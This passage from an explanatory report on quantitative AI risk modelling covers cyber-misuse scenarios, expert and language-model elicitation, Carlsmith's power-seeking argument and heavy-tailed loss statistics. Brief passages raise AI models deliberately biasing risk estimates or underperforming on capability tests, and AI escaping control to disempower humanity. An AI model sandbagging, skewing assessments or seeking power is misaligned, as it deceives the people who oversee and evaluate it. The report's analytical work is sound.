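5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The researchers tested the review in step 3 by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert reviewing one model.

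In step 5, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a related distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b, and a mean of

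(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's answers lead to a minimum of 5 attackers, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 75. The mean is then 20, twice the most likely value.

Each run picks one expert at random and samples a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of mixing them with an optimist's low ones.

The simulation has a single loop, and all its randomness represents uncertainty about the true averages. The top of the range is therefore a high estimate of the average year's damage, not an estimate of the damage in an unusually bad year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably underestimates the risk when damage has a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

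### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to scenarios that range from phishing by lone amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The best AI systems at the time of the study solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The paper also models a future AI system that reliably solves every task in both.

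With the AI of the time, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. It rose further with the future system. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but the estimation method may explain part of the drop. Language models generated the estimates for these scenarios. Their output included the rationale that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. If a baseline range has a long upper tail, cutting off that tail lowers the mean even when the most likely value stays the same.

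The researchers compare logarithms to find which factor contributes most to an increase in expected damage. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the probability of success, expected damage rises eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts for ln 2 / ln 8, or one third, of that increase, and the probability of success accounts for two thirds. None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

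The most detailed figures are for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by groups of about ten criminals. The baseline column shows single best guesses. The other two columns show the most likely value and a 90% range, based on language models' estimates.

| | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
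| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.5 million) |
| Expected yearly damage, including ransoms | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

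AI raises the estimated probability that an attack succeeds when both figures are calculated the same way. Multiplying the best guesses for each step of an attack gives the baseline of 6.4%, and multiplying the most likely values for the same steps with the AI of late 2025 gives about 11%. The 1.6% in the AI column is the peak of a simulated distribution, so it isn't directly comparable with the baseline.

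The gap between 11% and 1.6% shows how much the choice of summary matters. For most steps, the most likely value is close to the top of its range. Each simulation run multiplies values for many such steps, and nearly every run includes a few low ones. The product of the most likely values is therefore close to the top of the simulated range.

The baseline passes a rough check. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much per person as these groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. But this check covers only the world without AI, and only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the baseline damage.

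Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first.

### Language models as estimators

SaferAI asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine accepted. They estimated only the small-business ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to play five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

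On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so the differences multiply. If the model's estimate of each quantity were half the human one, expected damage would be one eighth as large. In the full simulation, the humans sometimes estimated an increase in damage more than ten times as large as the language model did.

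The humans also gave much more weight to extreme outcomes than the language model did. Their mean was higher than three quarters of their simulated values, so a minority of very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected damage. They became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems. The language model showed no such pattern, and it sometimes estimated less damage from a more capable system.

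If the same difference holds for the other eight scenarios, their estimates are lower than human experts would give. But the experts' answers aren't reliable either. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models on quantities with known answers. On three security benchmarks, the panels' estimates correlated with real results, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.95. In one comparison, a panel's estimates were closer to those of a group of human experts than two human groups' estimates were to each other. These results are good evidence that language models can judge how hard a security task is, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how many more criminals will attack once AI can do that task, because there is no known answer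 to check those estimates against.

The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues also raises a concern about circularity. The estimators are the same kind of system as the one they assess, so they may share its blind spots, and a more capable model might deliberately bias its answers.

### Thresholds and bands

In their white paper, Jackson and colleagues consider when the cyber risk from an AI model becomes unacceptable. Most AI companies define that point in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, though one exception is the company Magic, whose policy includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that would turn verbal definitions into probabilities, and they use phishing as a worked example.

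Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask how to avoid overlooking a hazard. Their assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. For likelihood they multiply three probabilities:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

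If these are 50%, 10% and 4%, their product is 0.2%. The assessors report a broad band rather than the exact figure and combine it with a severity level.

| | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Past attacks, benchmark scores, expert estimates of each factor | A range for expected yearly damage in dollars |
| Bayesian-network thresholds | Test results, reports of attacks, strength of defences | The probability that risk has passed a set limit |
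| Wisakanto and colleagues | A structured list of hazards and assessors' judgements | A band for likelihood and a level for severity |

SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but it mainly uses them to multiply estimates together. The networks don't contain enough information to, for example, update the probability of one step after learning that another has succeeded. The threshold proposal relies on that kind of updating.

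The three methods could easily give different results for the same AI model. SaferAI assumes that defences stay as they are, while the threshold network includes them as variables. If companies adopted AI defences quickly, SaferAI's estimate would stay high and the network's would fall. A doubling of the risk, as between the last two columns of the ransomware table, would be a significant change in SaferAI's estimate. It might not move a hazard out of its band, because the bands span orders of magnitude, although even a small change would move a hazard that was near the edge of its band.

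Scenario models could also differ in which risks they treat as important. SaferAI favours scenarios with historical precedents, so it may leave out an entirely new kind of attack. A systematic list of hazards is more likely to include such an attack, but there would be little evidence for its probability. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report recommends using several models, because they may point to the same safeguard as the most helpful even when their damage estimates are far apart.

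### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether AI systems will escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain power over people and their surroundings. Unlike cyberattacks, this has never happened, so there is no record to start from. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

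| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
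| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, and small changes to those probabilities change the result a lot. Adding five percentage points to each gives 8%, and subtracting five gives 3%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The report's reviewers used the same premises, and their estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

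Because the reviewers answered the same questions, a reader can see which premise they disagree about. But the spread in their answers also means that the structure does little to settle the probability, which still depends on who supplies the numbers.

### The mean and the typical value

Froolow (2022), in *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation on Carlsmith's premises. Each run drew a probability for each premise from different people's estimates, then multiplied the probabilities together. Most runs gave a low risk, and a minority gave a very high one. Froolow summarised the results with a geometric mean, which is close to the typical run, and got about 1.6%, well below the arithmetic mean.

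A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and for each step half the experts say 80% and half say 20%. Picking the answers separately for each step gives:

| Steps at 80% | Share of runs | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 4 | 16% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0 | 3% | 0.03% |

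The arithmetic mean is 3.1% and the geometric mean is 1.0%. In half the runs the risk is 0.5% or less. The top two rows contain fewer than a fifth of the runs but account for about three quarters of the mean.

If the runs represent equally credible values of the true risk, the arithmetic mean is the right number to use for a single decision, just as the bank's expected loss depended on the average run. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's estimates of one probability, but that is a different task from averaging over possible values of the risk.

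The typical value is still useful because it shows that the risk may well be low, and that finding out whether it is could be very valuable.

This example also makes a less visible assumption, that the answers for different steps are independent, which matters even more. The simulation picks each step's answer separately, as if someone who is pessimistic about one step were no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. If the same experts say 80% every time, the only possible results are 33% and 0.03%. The mean is then 16%, five times as high as when the answers are picked separately, although every individual answer is the same. SaferAI avoids this problem by taking all the factors in a run from one expert.

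### Do long chains push the answer down?

Many readers of Carlsmith's report objected that a long chain of premises almost guarantees a low estimate. People rarely give a probability above 90% to anything uncertain, so each additional premise lowers the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump about even odds of clearing each.

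Part of the problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of clearing each later one should be well above 50%. Similarly, Carlsmith's fifth premise applies only in a world where AI systems have already caused over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. People who picture today's world when they estimate its probability will give too low a figure.

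A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. SaferAI's formulas can include a term for unlisted routes, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity.

One reply is that multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result, however long the chain is, if every premise is necessary and every probability takes the earlier premises into account. The bias comes from the probabilities people assign, and it can also work in the other direction. Someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control, and gives each 80%, will conclude that the chance of losing control is 74%. Estimating the final outcome directly, or rewriting the chain with fewer premises, is therefore a useful check.

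It is unclear whether direct estimates are better. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader argued that experts should just estimate the total damage. Experts can then allow for effects that the chain leaves out, such as criminals attacking more once attacks become profitable, or companies spending more on defence once losses grow. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leaves each expert imagining a different scenario. They also mentioned a textbook that cites three studies supporting breaking estimates down, but acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model.

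The reader's strongest point was that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the whole. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total damage, they must disagree about how the factors combine. The chain combines them in one particular way, which the experts weren't asked about.

Leaving out better defences makes the estimate too high, but leaving out links between factors can make it too low. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 attacks a year, with equal probability, and their chance of success is either 2% or 10%, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 20 × 6% = 1.2 a year. If a high success rate attracts more attackers, so that 30 attacks always go with a 10% success rate, it is 1.6. SaferAI's researchers could add such links, but each one requires another uncertain estimate, and with ten factors there are 45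 pairs to consider.

The researchers plan to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the chain. For now, the objection is a good reason to distrust a low probability that comes from multiplying a long chain of estimates, but not to assume that the true probability is high.

### Checks against events

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents, and its post lists this as an open problem. Jackson and colleagues' white paper recounts that in November 2025, a month after SaferAI's simulations, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. This early report fits badly with SaferAI's espionage result. A single campaign can't show whether total damage has risen, but it is evidence against the argument the language models generated, that AI tools would mostly get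 in the way of such attackers.

Forecasts about biological risk have had a more direct test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Experts and forecasters didn't expect these abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that some had already arrived.

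A later trial measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the trial's results with forecasts made by people who had not seen them. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants with only the internet and 27% of those who also had a language model would complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 7% and 5%, so the trial found no improvement from language models on this measure. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, came closer to the results than specialists in biosecurity and virology.

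In these two cases, people underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests and overestimated how much it would help in practice. The second error involves translating test scores into real-world success, which experts also do in SaferAI's fifth step. This error doesn't show that SaferAI's cyber estimates are too high, because software attacks need no laboratory skills and the trial used models from mid-2025. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters only slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

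Carlsmith's estimate is much harder to check. His premises cover the period up to 2070, and AI progress so far is evidence mainly about the first two, which he already considered likely. The reviewers disagreed most about whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, and no event has yet settled either question.

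## How much does the answer depend on the assumed input distributions?

Someone has to choose a distribution for each uncertain input in a scenario model. The choice often makes little difference to estimates of ordinary losses, but it can change estimates of rare, severe losses by a factor of thousands. Simulating more years doesn't reduce this dependence on the chosen distribution.

### Where the inputs come from

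The best source for an input distribution is a long record of the quantity itself. The analyst fits several standard distributions to the data and keeps one that matches well. Even a distribution that closely matches the ordinary losses can be badly wrong about the largest ones.

When analysts have no records, they usually ask experts for a range and fit a distribution to it. The density of a triangular distribution rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. The PERT distribution, a type of beta distribution, uses the same three numbers but puts more weight near the most likely value. A lognormal distribution has no highest value, so the analyst can treat the expert's limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles and the best guess as the median.

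Suppose the evening check at the imaginary bank misses a wrong release. An expert estimates a 1% chance that the release will then spread, with limits of 0.1% and 10%.

| Shape | Average | Chance of a value above 5% | Chance of a value above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 3.7% | 28% | 0 |
| PERT | 2.4% | 7% | 0 |
| Lognormal | 2.7% | 13% | 5% |

The expected loss from the $1 billion disaster is proportional to the average, so it is about 1.6 times as large with the triangular shape as with the PERT shape. Both shapes also rule out anything above the expert's highest value. Murray and colleagues avoid this for quantities such as the number of attackers by adjusting the PERT distribution's limits until the expert's range contains the probability the expert assigned to it.

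### Same range, different tail

The bank's simulation used a lognormal distribution for the size of a loss, with 5% of losses below $10,000 and 5% above $1 million. A Pareto distribution can meet the same two conditions. Its exceedance probability is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

where θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The probability must be 0.95 at $10,000 and 0.05 at $1 million, and dividing one condition by the other gives 100^α = 19. The exponent is therefore about 0.64, and θ is about $9,200.

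With this distribution, the 99.9th percentile of a single loss is about $454 million instead of $7.6 million. The yearly chance of a loss above $7.6 million is about 2.7% instead of 0.2%.

The median loss is $27,000 for the Pareto and $100,000 for the lognormal, so a few dozen recorded losses would probably show which fits better. But the bank could use a distribution that is lognormal up to $1 million and Pareto above it. That distribution has the same 99.9th percentile of $454 million, and no number of losses below $1 million could rule it out. The table compares several tails attached to the same distribution of ordinary losses.

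| Tail above $1 million | 99.9th percentile of one loss | Average loss | Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $7.6 million | $266,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $7.1 million | $259,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $13.6 million | $309,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | $50 million | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 0.64 | $454 million | Infinite | 1 in 190 |

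The bank should expect a loss above $1 million only once in ten years, so it will need a very long time to tell from its own records which row is right. Simulating more years would only make the figures in each row more precise.

When α is 1 or less, the average loss and expected shortfall are both infinite, although value at risk is finite. Any simulation still gives a finite average loss, but that average keeps growing as the analyst adds runs. With α at 0.64, a hundred times as many runs typically raise it about thirteenfold.

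No real bank can lose an infinite amount, so the analyst might cap the losses. With the full Pareto distribution, the average loss is $0.7 million if the cap is $100 million, $1.7 million if it is $1 billion, and $3.8 million if it is $10 billion. This average depends heavily on the cap, which was not determined from the loss data. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results.

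Sharing losses of this kind also makes a very large loss more likely. If two banks with independent losses split them equally, each bank's chance of a very large loss from each pair of losses would be 28% higher. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers of AI agents could face the same effect, with each new policy adding more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover.

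### Are tails this heavy realistic?

Exponents below 1 are common in related records. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for frauds detected in companies. For operational losses at banks, the estimates run from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six are below 1, but only two significantly so. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite-mean tails.

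A wide enough lognormal distribution can produce loss estimates that are just as alarming. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted one to cyber losses and found a median of $108,000, close to the bank's, but an average of $16.8 million. Those two figures imply a 99.9th percentile of about $2 billion.

These records may exaggerate the tail if large losses are more likely than small ones to become public. They also cover many firms of different sizes, while the bank wants to know about one system. Still, they make the bank's original assumption look optimistic.

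In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its automated system sent erroneous orders. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses this case to set the scale of its financial tail. Under the bank's lognormal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 600 million years. Knight Capital's loss doesn't show that the Pareto distribution is right for the bank, because a trading firm has different exposures from a payment approver.

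### Borrowing from similar events

AI systems have short records, so analysts often borrow a distribution from something older. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes two ways to do this. The first takes the distribution for an earlier kind of automation and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_old(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

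Each F(t) is the probability of a value no larger than t. The extreme part has a heavy tail, and experts can choose ε. The second way is to assume that the AI performs like the process it replaces, then refit the distribution as records accumulate.

Refitting corrects the tail slowly. If the AI causes an extreme failure in one task out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 tasks will contain none.

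Perrier demonstrates the approach on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI usually improves each stage but occasionally fails badly. One version of the simulation links the stages with a copula, which makes their random draws depend on each other. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. With AI, minor failures are less likely in the chain, but the system can go straight from normal operation to major failure.

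| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of runs | No AI | AI in the warehouse only | AI in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain | 130 | 166 | 211 |

The two rows use different cost assumptions, so only the direction of change is comparable. Putting AI in the warehouse lowers the tail risk in the first model and raises it in the second, so two businesses that each ran a different model could reach opposite conclusions.

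The extreme failures in both rows are assumed rather than measured, so neither row is evidence about real AI. The "extreme" forecast errors average 3.7, while the AI's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so many ordinary errors are larger than the average "extreme" one. The reported averages also imply that the copula version adds forecast errors, which can be negative, to picking and delivery times, so a large negative error cancels out a delay.

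Where real records are missing, Perrier suggests asking a language model to invent outcomes and fitting the distribution to those. The example prompt describes the AI forecaster as usually accurate but occasionally producing large outliers, so a distribution fitted to the invented outcomes would largely reproduce the analyst's own assumption.

The bank could use records of clerks' mistakes more safely for some inputs than for others. The records may be a good guide to the size of a single wrong payment, which depends mostly on the payment. They are less likely to be a good guide to the number and timing of the AI's mistakes, because clerks make different mistakes on different days, while every copy of an AI model can repeat the same one until somebody stops it.

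Even past AI incidents may be a poor guide to later ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident are rising. If so, a distribution fitted to past incidents would overstate how often AI causes losses and understate how large they can be.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the bank has three safeguards against a disastrous payment, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases (0.01³). If a common cause, such as a corrupted customer database, disables all three 0.1% of the time, they fail together about once in 1,000 cases. That is a thousand times as often, although each safeguard still fails 1% of the time overall.

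Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference. Making each one more reliable would hardly help, and neither would adding a fourth that uses the same database.

If the bank knows only that each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail together could be anywhere from zero to 1%. The upper limit applies if they always fail at the same moments. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, includes such bounds for cases where it is unknown how the failures depend on each other. It also gives credit for a safeguard only if tests show that the safeguard works under realistic failures.

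Safeguards that use AI may share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a direct link.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models can correct their mistakes. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model got half the questions wrong, independent errors would make all 15 wrong on only 0.003%. These figures are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't give the joint failure rate of the bank's safeguards, because exam questions with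 a tempting wrong option may produce more shared errors than fraud checks do.

Failures at different organisations can also be dependent. Suppose 1,000 banks use the same approver and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten banks have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If the failures all come from one fault in the shared model, all 1,000 banks have one in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years. The expected number is ten a year in both cases. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies such simultaneous failures as a main reason insurers would struggle to cover the failure of a widely used model.

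Risk estimates for different scenarios can share a source of error. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario that relies on its test scores will understate the risk.

### Correlation and copulas

A common cause is easy to model if the analyst can name it. Otherwise, analysts usually measure how strongly two quantities move together. The ordinary correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and describes how close their relationship is to a straight line. It is undefined for Pareto losses with an exponent of 2 or less, because their variance is infinite. Rank correlation avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the values.

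Neither number shows what happens in the worst years. For that, the analyst must choose a copula, which describes how the percentiles of several quantities depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each quantity. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula:

1. Draw two normal variables with the chosen correlation.
2. Convert each one to its percentile.
3. Look up that percentile in the distribution of the quantity it represents.

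Suppose the bank also uses an AI system for lending, and the yearly losses of the two systems have a copula correlation of 0.5. Under a Gaussian copula, if the payment system has one of its worst 1% of years, the lending system has a 13% chance of doing so too. For the worst 0.1% of years, the chance falls to about 5%, and it approaches zero for still rarer years, so the most extreme losses are almost independent.

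A t copula replaces the normal variables with ones that can have large values at the same time. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (which control how heavy the tails are), the chances are about 29% and 26%, and they never fall below 25%. Both systems then have a one-in-1,000 year at the same time about once in 3,800 years, compared with once in 18,500 years under the Gaussian copula and once in a million years if they are independent.

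The two copulas look similar in ordinary years, so they are hard to tell apart with only a short record. Perrier uses a Gaussian copula, which is a poor choice for studying AI failures that spread from one stage to the next, because it makes joint extremes rare. Murray and colleagues chose not to use copulas, to keep things simple.

### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

Nested simulation, the two-loop method that separates incomplete knowledge from chance variation, can also account for uncertainty about which family of distributions to use. The outer loop then draws both the family and the average number of wrong releases, and the inner loop simulates the years.

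The bank's plausible range is 0.24 to 7.2 wrong releases a year. Over that range, the yearly chance of a loss above $7.6 million runs from 0.3% to 9% with the Pareto distribution and from 0.02% to 0.7% with the lognormal. If the average is two wrong releases a year and the analyst considers both distributions equally likely, combining them into a single curve gives a chance of about 1.5%, which is far from the figure for either distribution.

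Nested simulation quickly becomes computationally demanding, since a thousand outer draws with 100,000 simulated years each add up to 100 million simulated years. Simulating fewer years per draw saves time, but random differences between the curves will then look like extra epistemic uncertainty. Murray and colleagues list nested simulation as a possible extension but leave it out to keep their model easy to interpret.

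The outer loop still needs a probability for each option, such as 50% for each distribution, and the bank may have no basis for choosing one. A probability box avoids this by giving only the highest and lowest exceedance curves that the analyst considers possible, without assigning probabilities to the curves between them.

Suppose the bank is sure that it averages two wrong releases a year and that 5% of losses exceed $1 million, but assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. Anywhere from none to all of those larger losses could exceed $7.6 million, so the yearly chance of a loss above that amount is between zero and 9.5%. The original estimate of 0.2% is within this range, but it depends on the assumed tail shape.

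Such a wide range can still settle a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. Murray and colleagues note that calculating with ranges of probabilities represents ignorance clearly but can take a lot of computing.

### Which assumptions could change the decision?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time, which can miss the combination of changes that matters. Suppose automation saves the bank $5 million a year before losses. The table gives the expected gain after losses.

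| | Lognormal losses | Pareto losses, capped at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong releases a year | $4.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 7.2 wrong releases a year | $3.1 million | −$6.9 million |

Starting from the top left, changing either assumption alone leaves automation worthwhile. Changing both makes it a bad choice.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and estimates how much of the variance in the result comes from each input and from combinations of them. With very heavy tails, the variance may be infinite or its estimate may depend on a handful of runs, so the analyst should work with the logarithm of the loss or the probability of crossing a threshold. The results apply only to the ranges and distributions the analyst tried, so the choice of distribution may seem not to matter if the analyst never considers a Pareto tail.

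### How reliable are experts' ranges?

An expert is well calibrated if the true values fall inside their 90% ranges 90% of the time. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which can affect the estimate as much as the choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution. Suppose the bank's range of $10,000 to $1 million came from an expert and contains only 60% of losses, with 20% below it and 20% above it. The lognormal distribution must then be much wider, and its 99.9th percentile rises from $7.6 million to about $470 million.

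Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four gaps around these values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, the test statistic is

T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

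where s_k is the observed share of answers in gap k and p_k is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If two true answers fall below the expert's ranges, two fall above, and three fall inside on each side of the median, T is 6.2 and the calibration score is 0.10. If three fall below, three above, and two inside on each side of the median, the score drops to 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, to avoid rewarding vague answers. The product is the expert's weight, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero.

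Most experts score poorly on calibration. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 studies with 453 experts and found that 75.1% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Only about 5% of well-calibrated experts should score that low.

But the standard score assumes that the test questions are independent. If several questions concern terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, one unexpected surge can make an expert wrong on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were strongly dependent. If the questions in the 45 studies provide only as much information as half that many independent questions, the share of scores below 0.05 falls to 52.5%. This is still about ten times what good calibration would produce, so poor calibration is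 probably common. Low scores can also come from estimates that are consistently too high or too low, so they don't measure overconfidence alone.

SaferAI tries to reduce overconfidence by asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. The experts also did simple calibration exercises, but each expert got equal weight.

### Does weighting experts improve the tail?

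Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). That result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparison used the same questions and scoring formula that had set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of combining 530 experts' predictions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% over an equally weighted combination of their medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' uncertainty, and a smaller part from the performance weights.

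Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in expert forecasts seem to have very heavy tails. Averaging best guesses alone can then fail, because the average may never converge as more forecasts are added, just as the average Pareto loss doesn't.

The method of averaging experts' distributions also affects tail-risk estimates. Suppose one expert believes the bank's lognormal distribution and another believes the Pareto. Averaging their probabilities at each loss size gives a 99.9th percentile of about $154 million. Averaging their two 99.9th percentiles gives $231 million, and averaging the logarithms of those percentiles gives $59 million.

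When the analyst averages the experts' probabilities, the expert with the heaviest-tailed distribution largely determines the probability of the most extreme losses. If nine experts give lognormal distributions and one gives a Pareto, the 99.9th percentile is only about $16 million, but the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million is about one in 1,900, compared with one in 1.2 million without the Pareto.

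Performance weights could easily remove that one expert, since Cooke's method typically gives nearly all the weight to one or two people. Yet the test questions provide almost no evidence about who is right that far into the tail. The studies that Calleo reanalysed used between 7 and 21 questions and asked for no percentile above the 95th. Asking for the 99.9th percentile would not solve the problem, because an expert whose stated 99.9th percentiles are really 99th percentiles would still have an 82% chance of seeing no true value exceed them in 20 independent questions.

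## How far can the estimates be trusted for systems with no track record?

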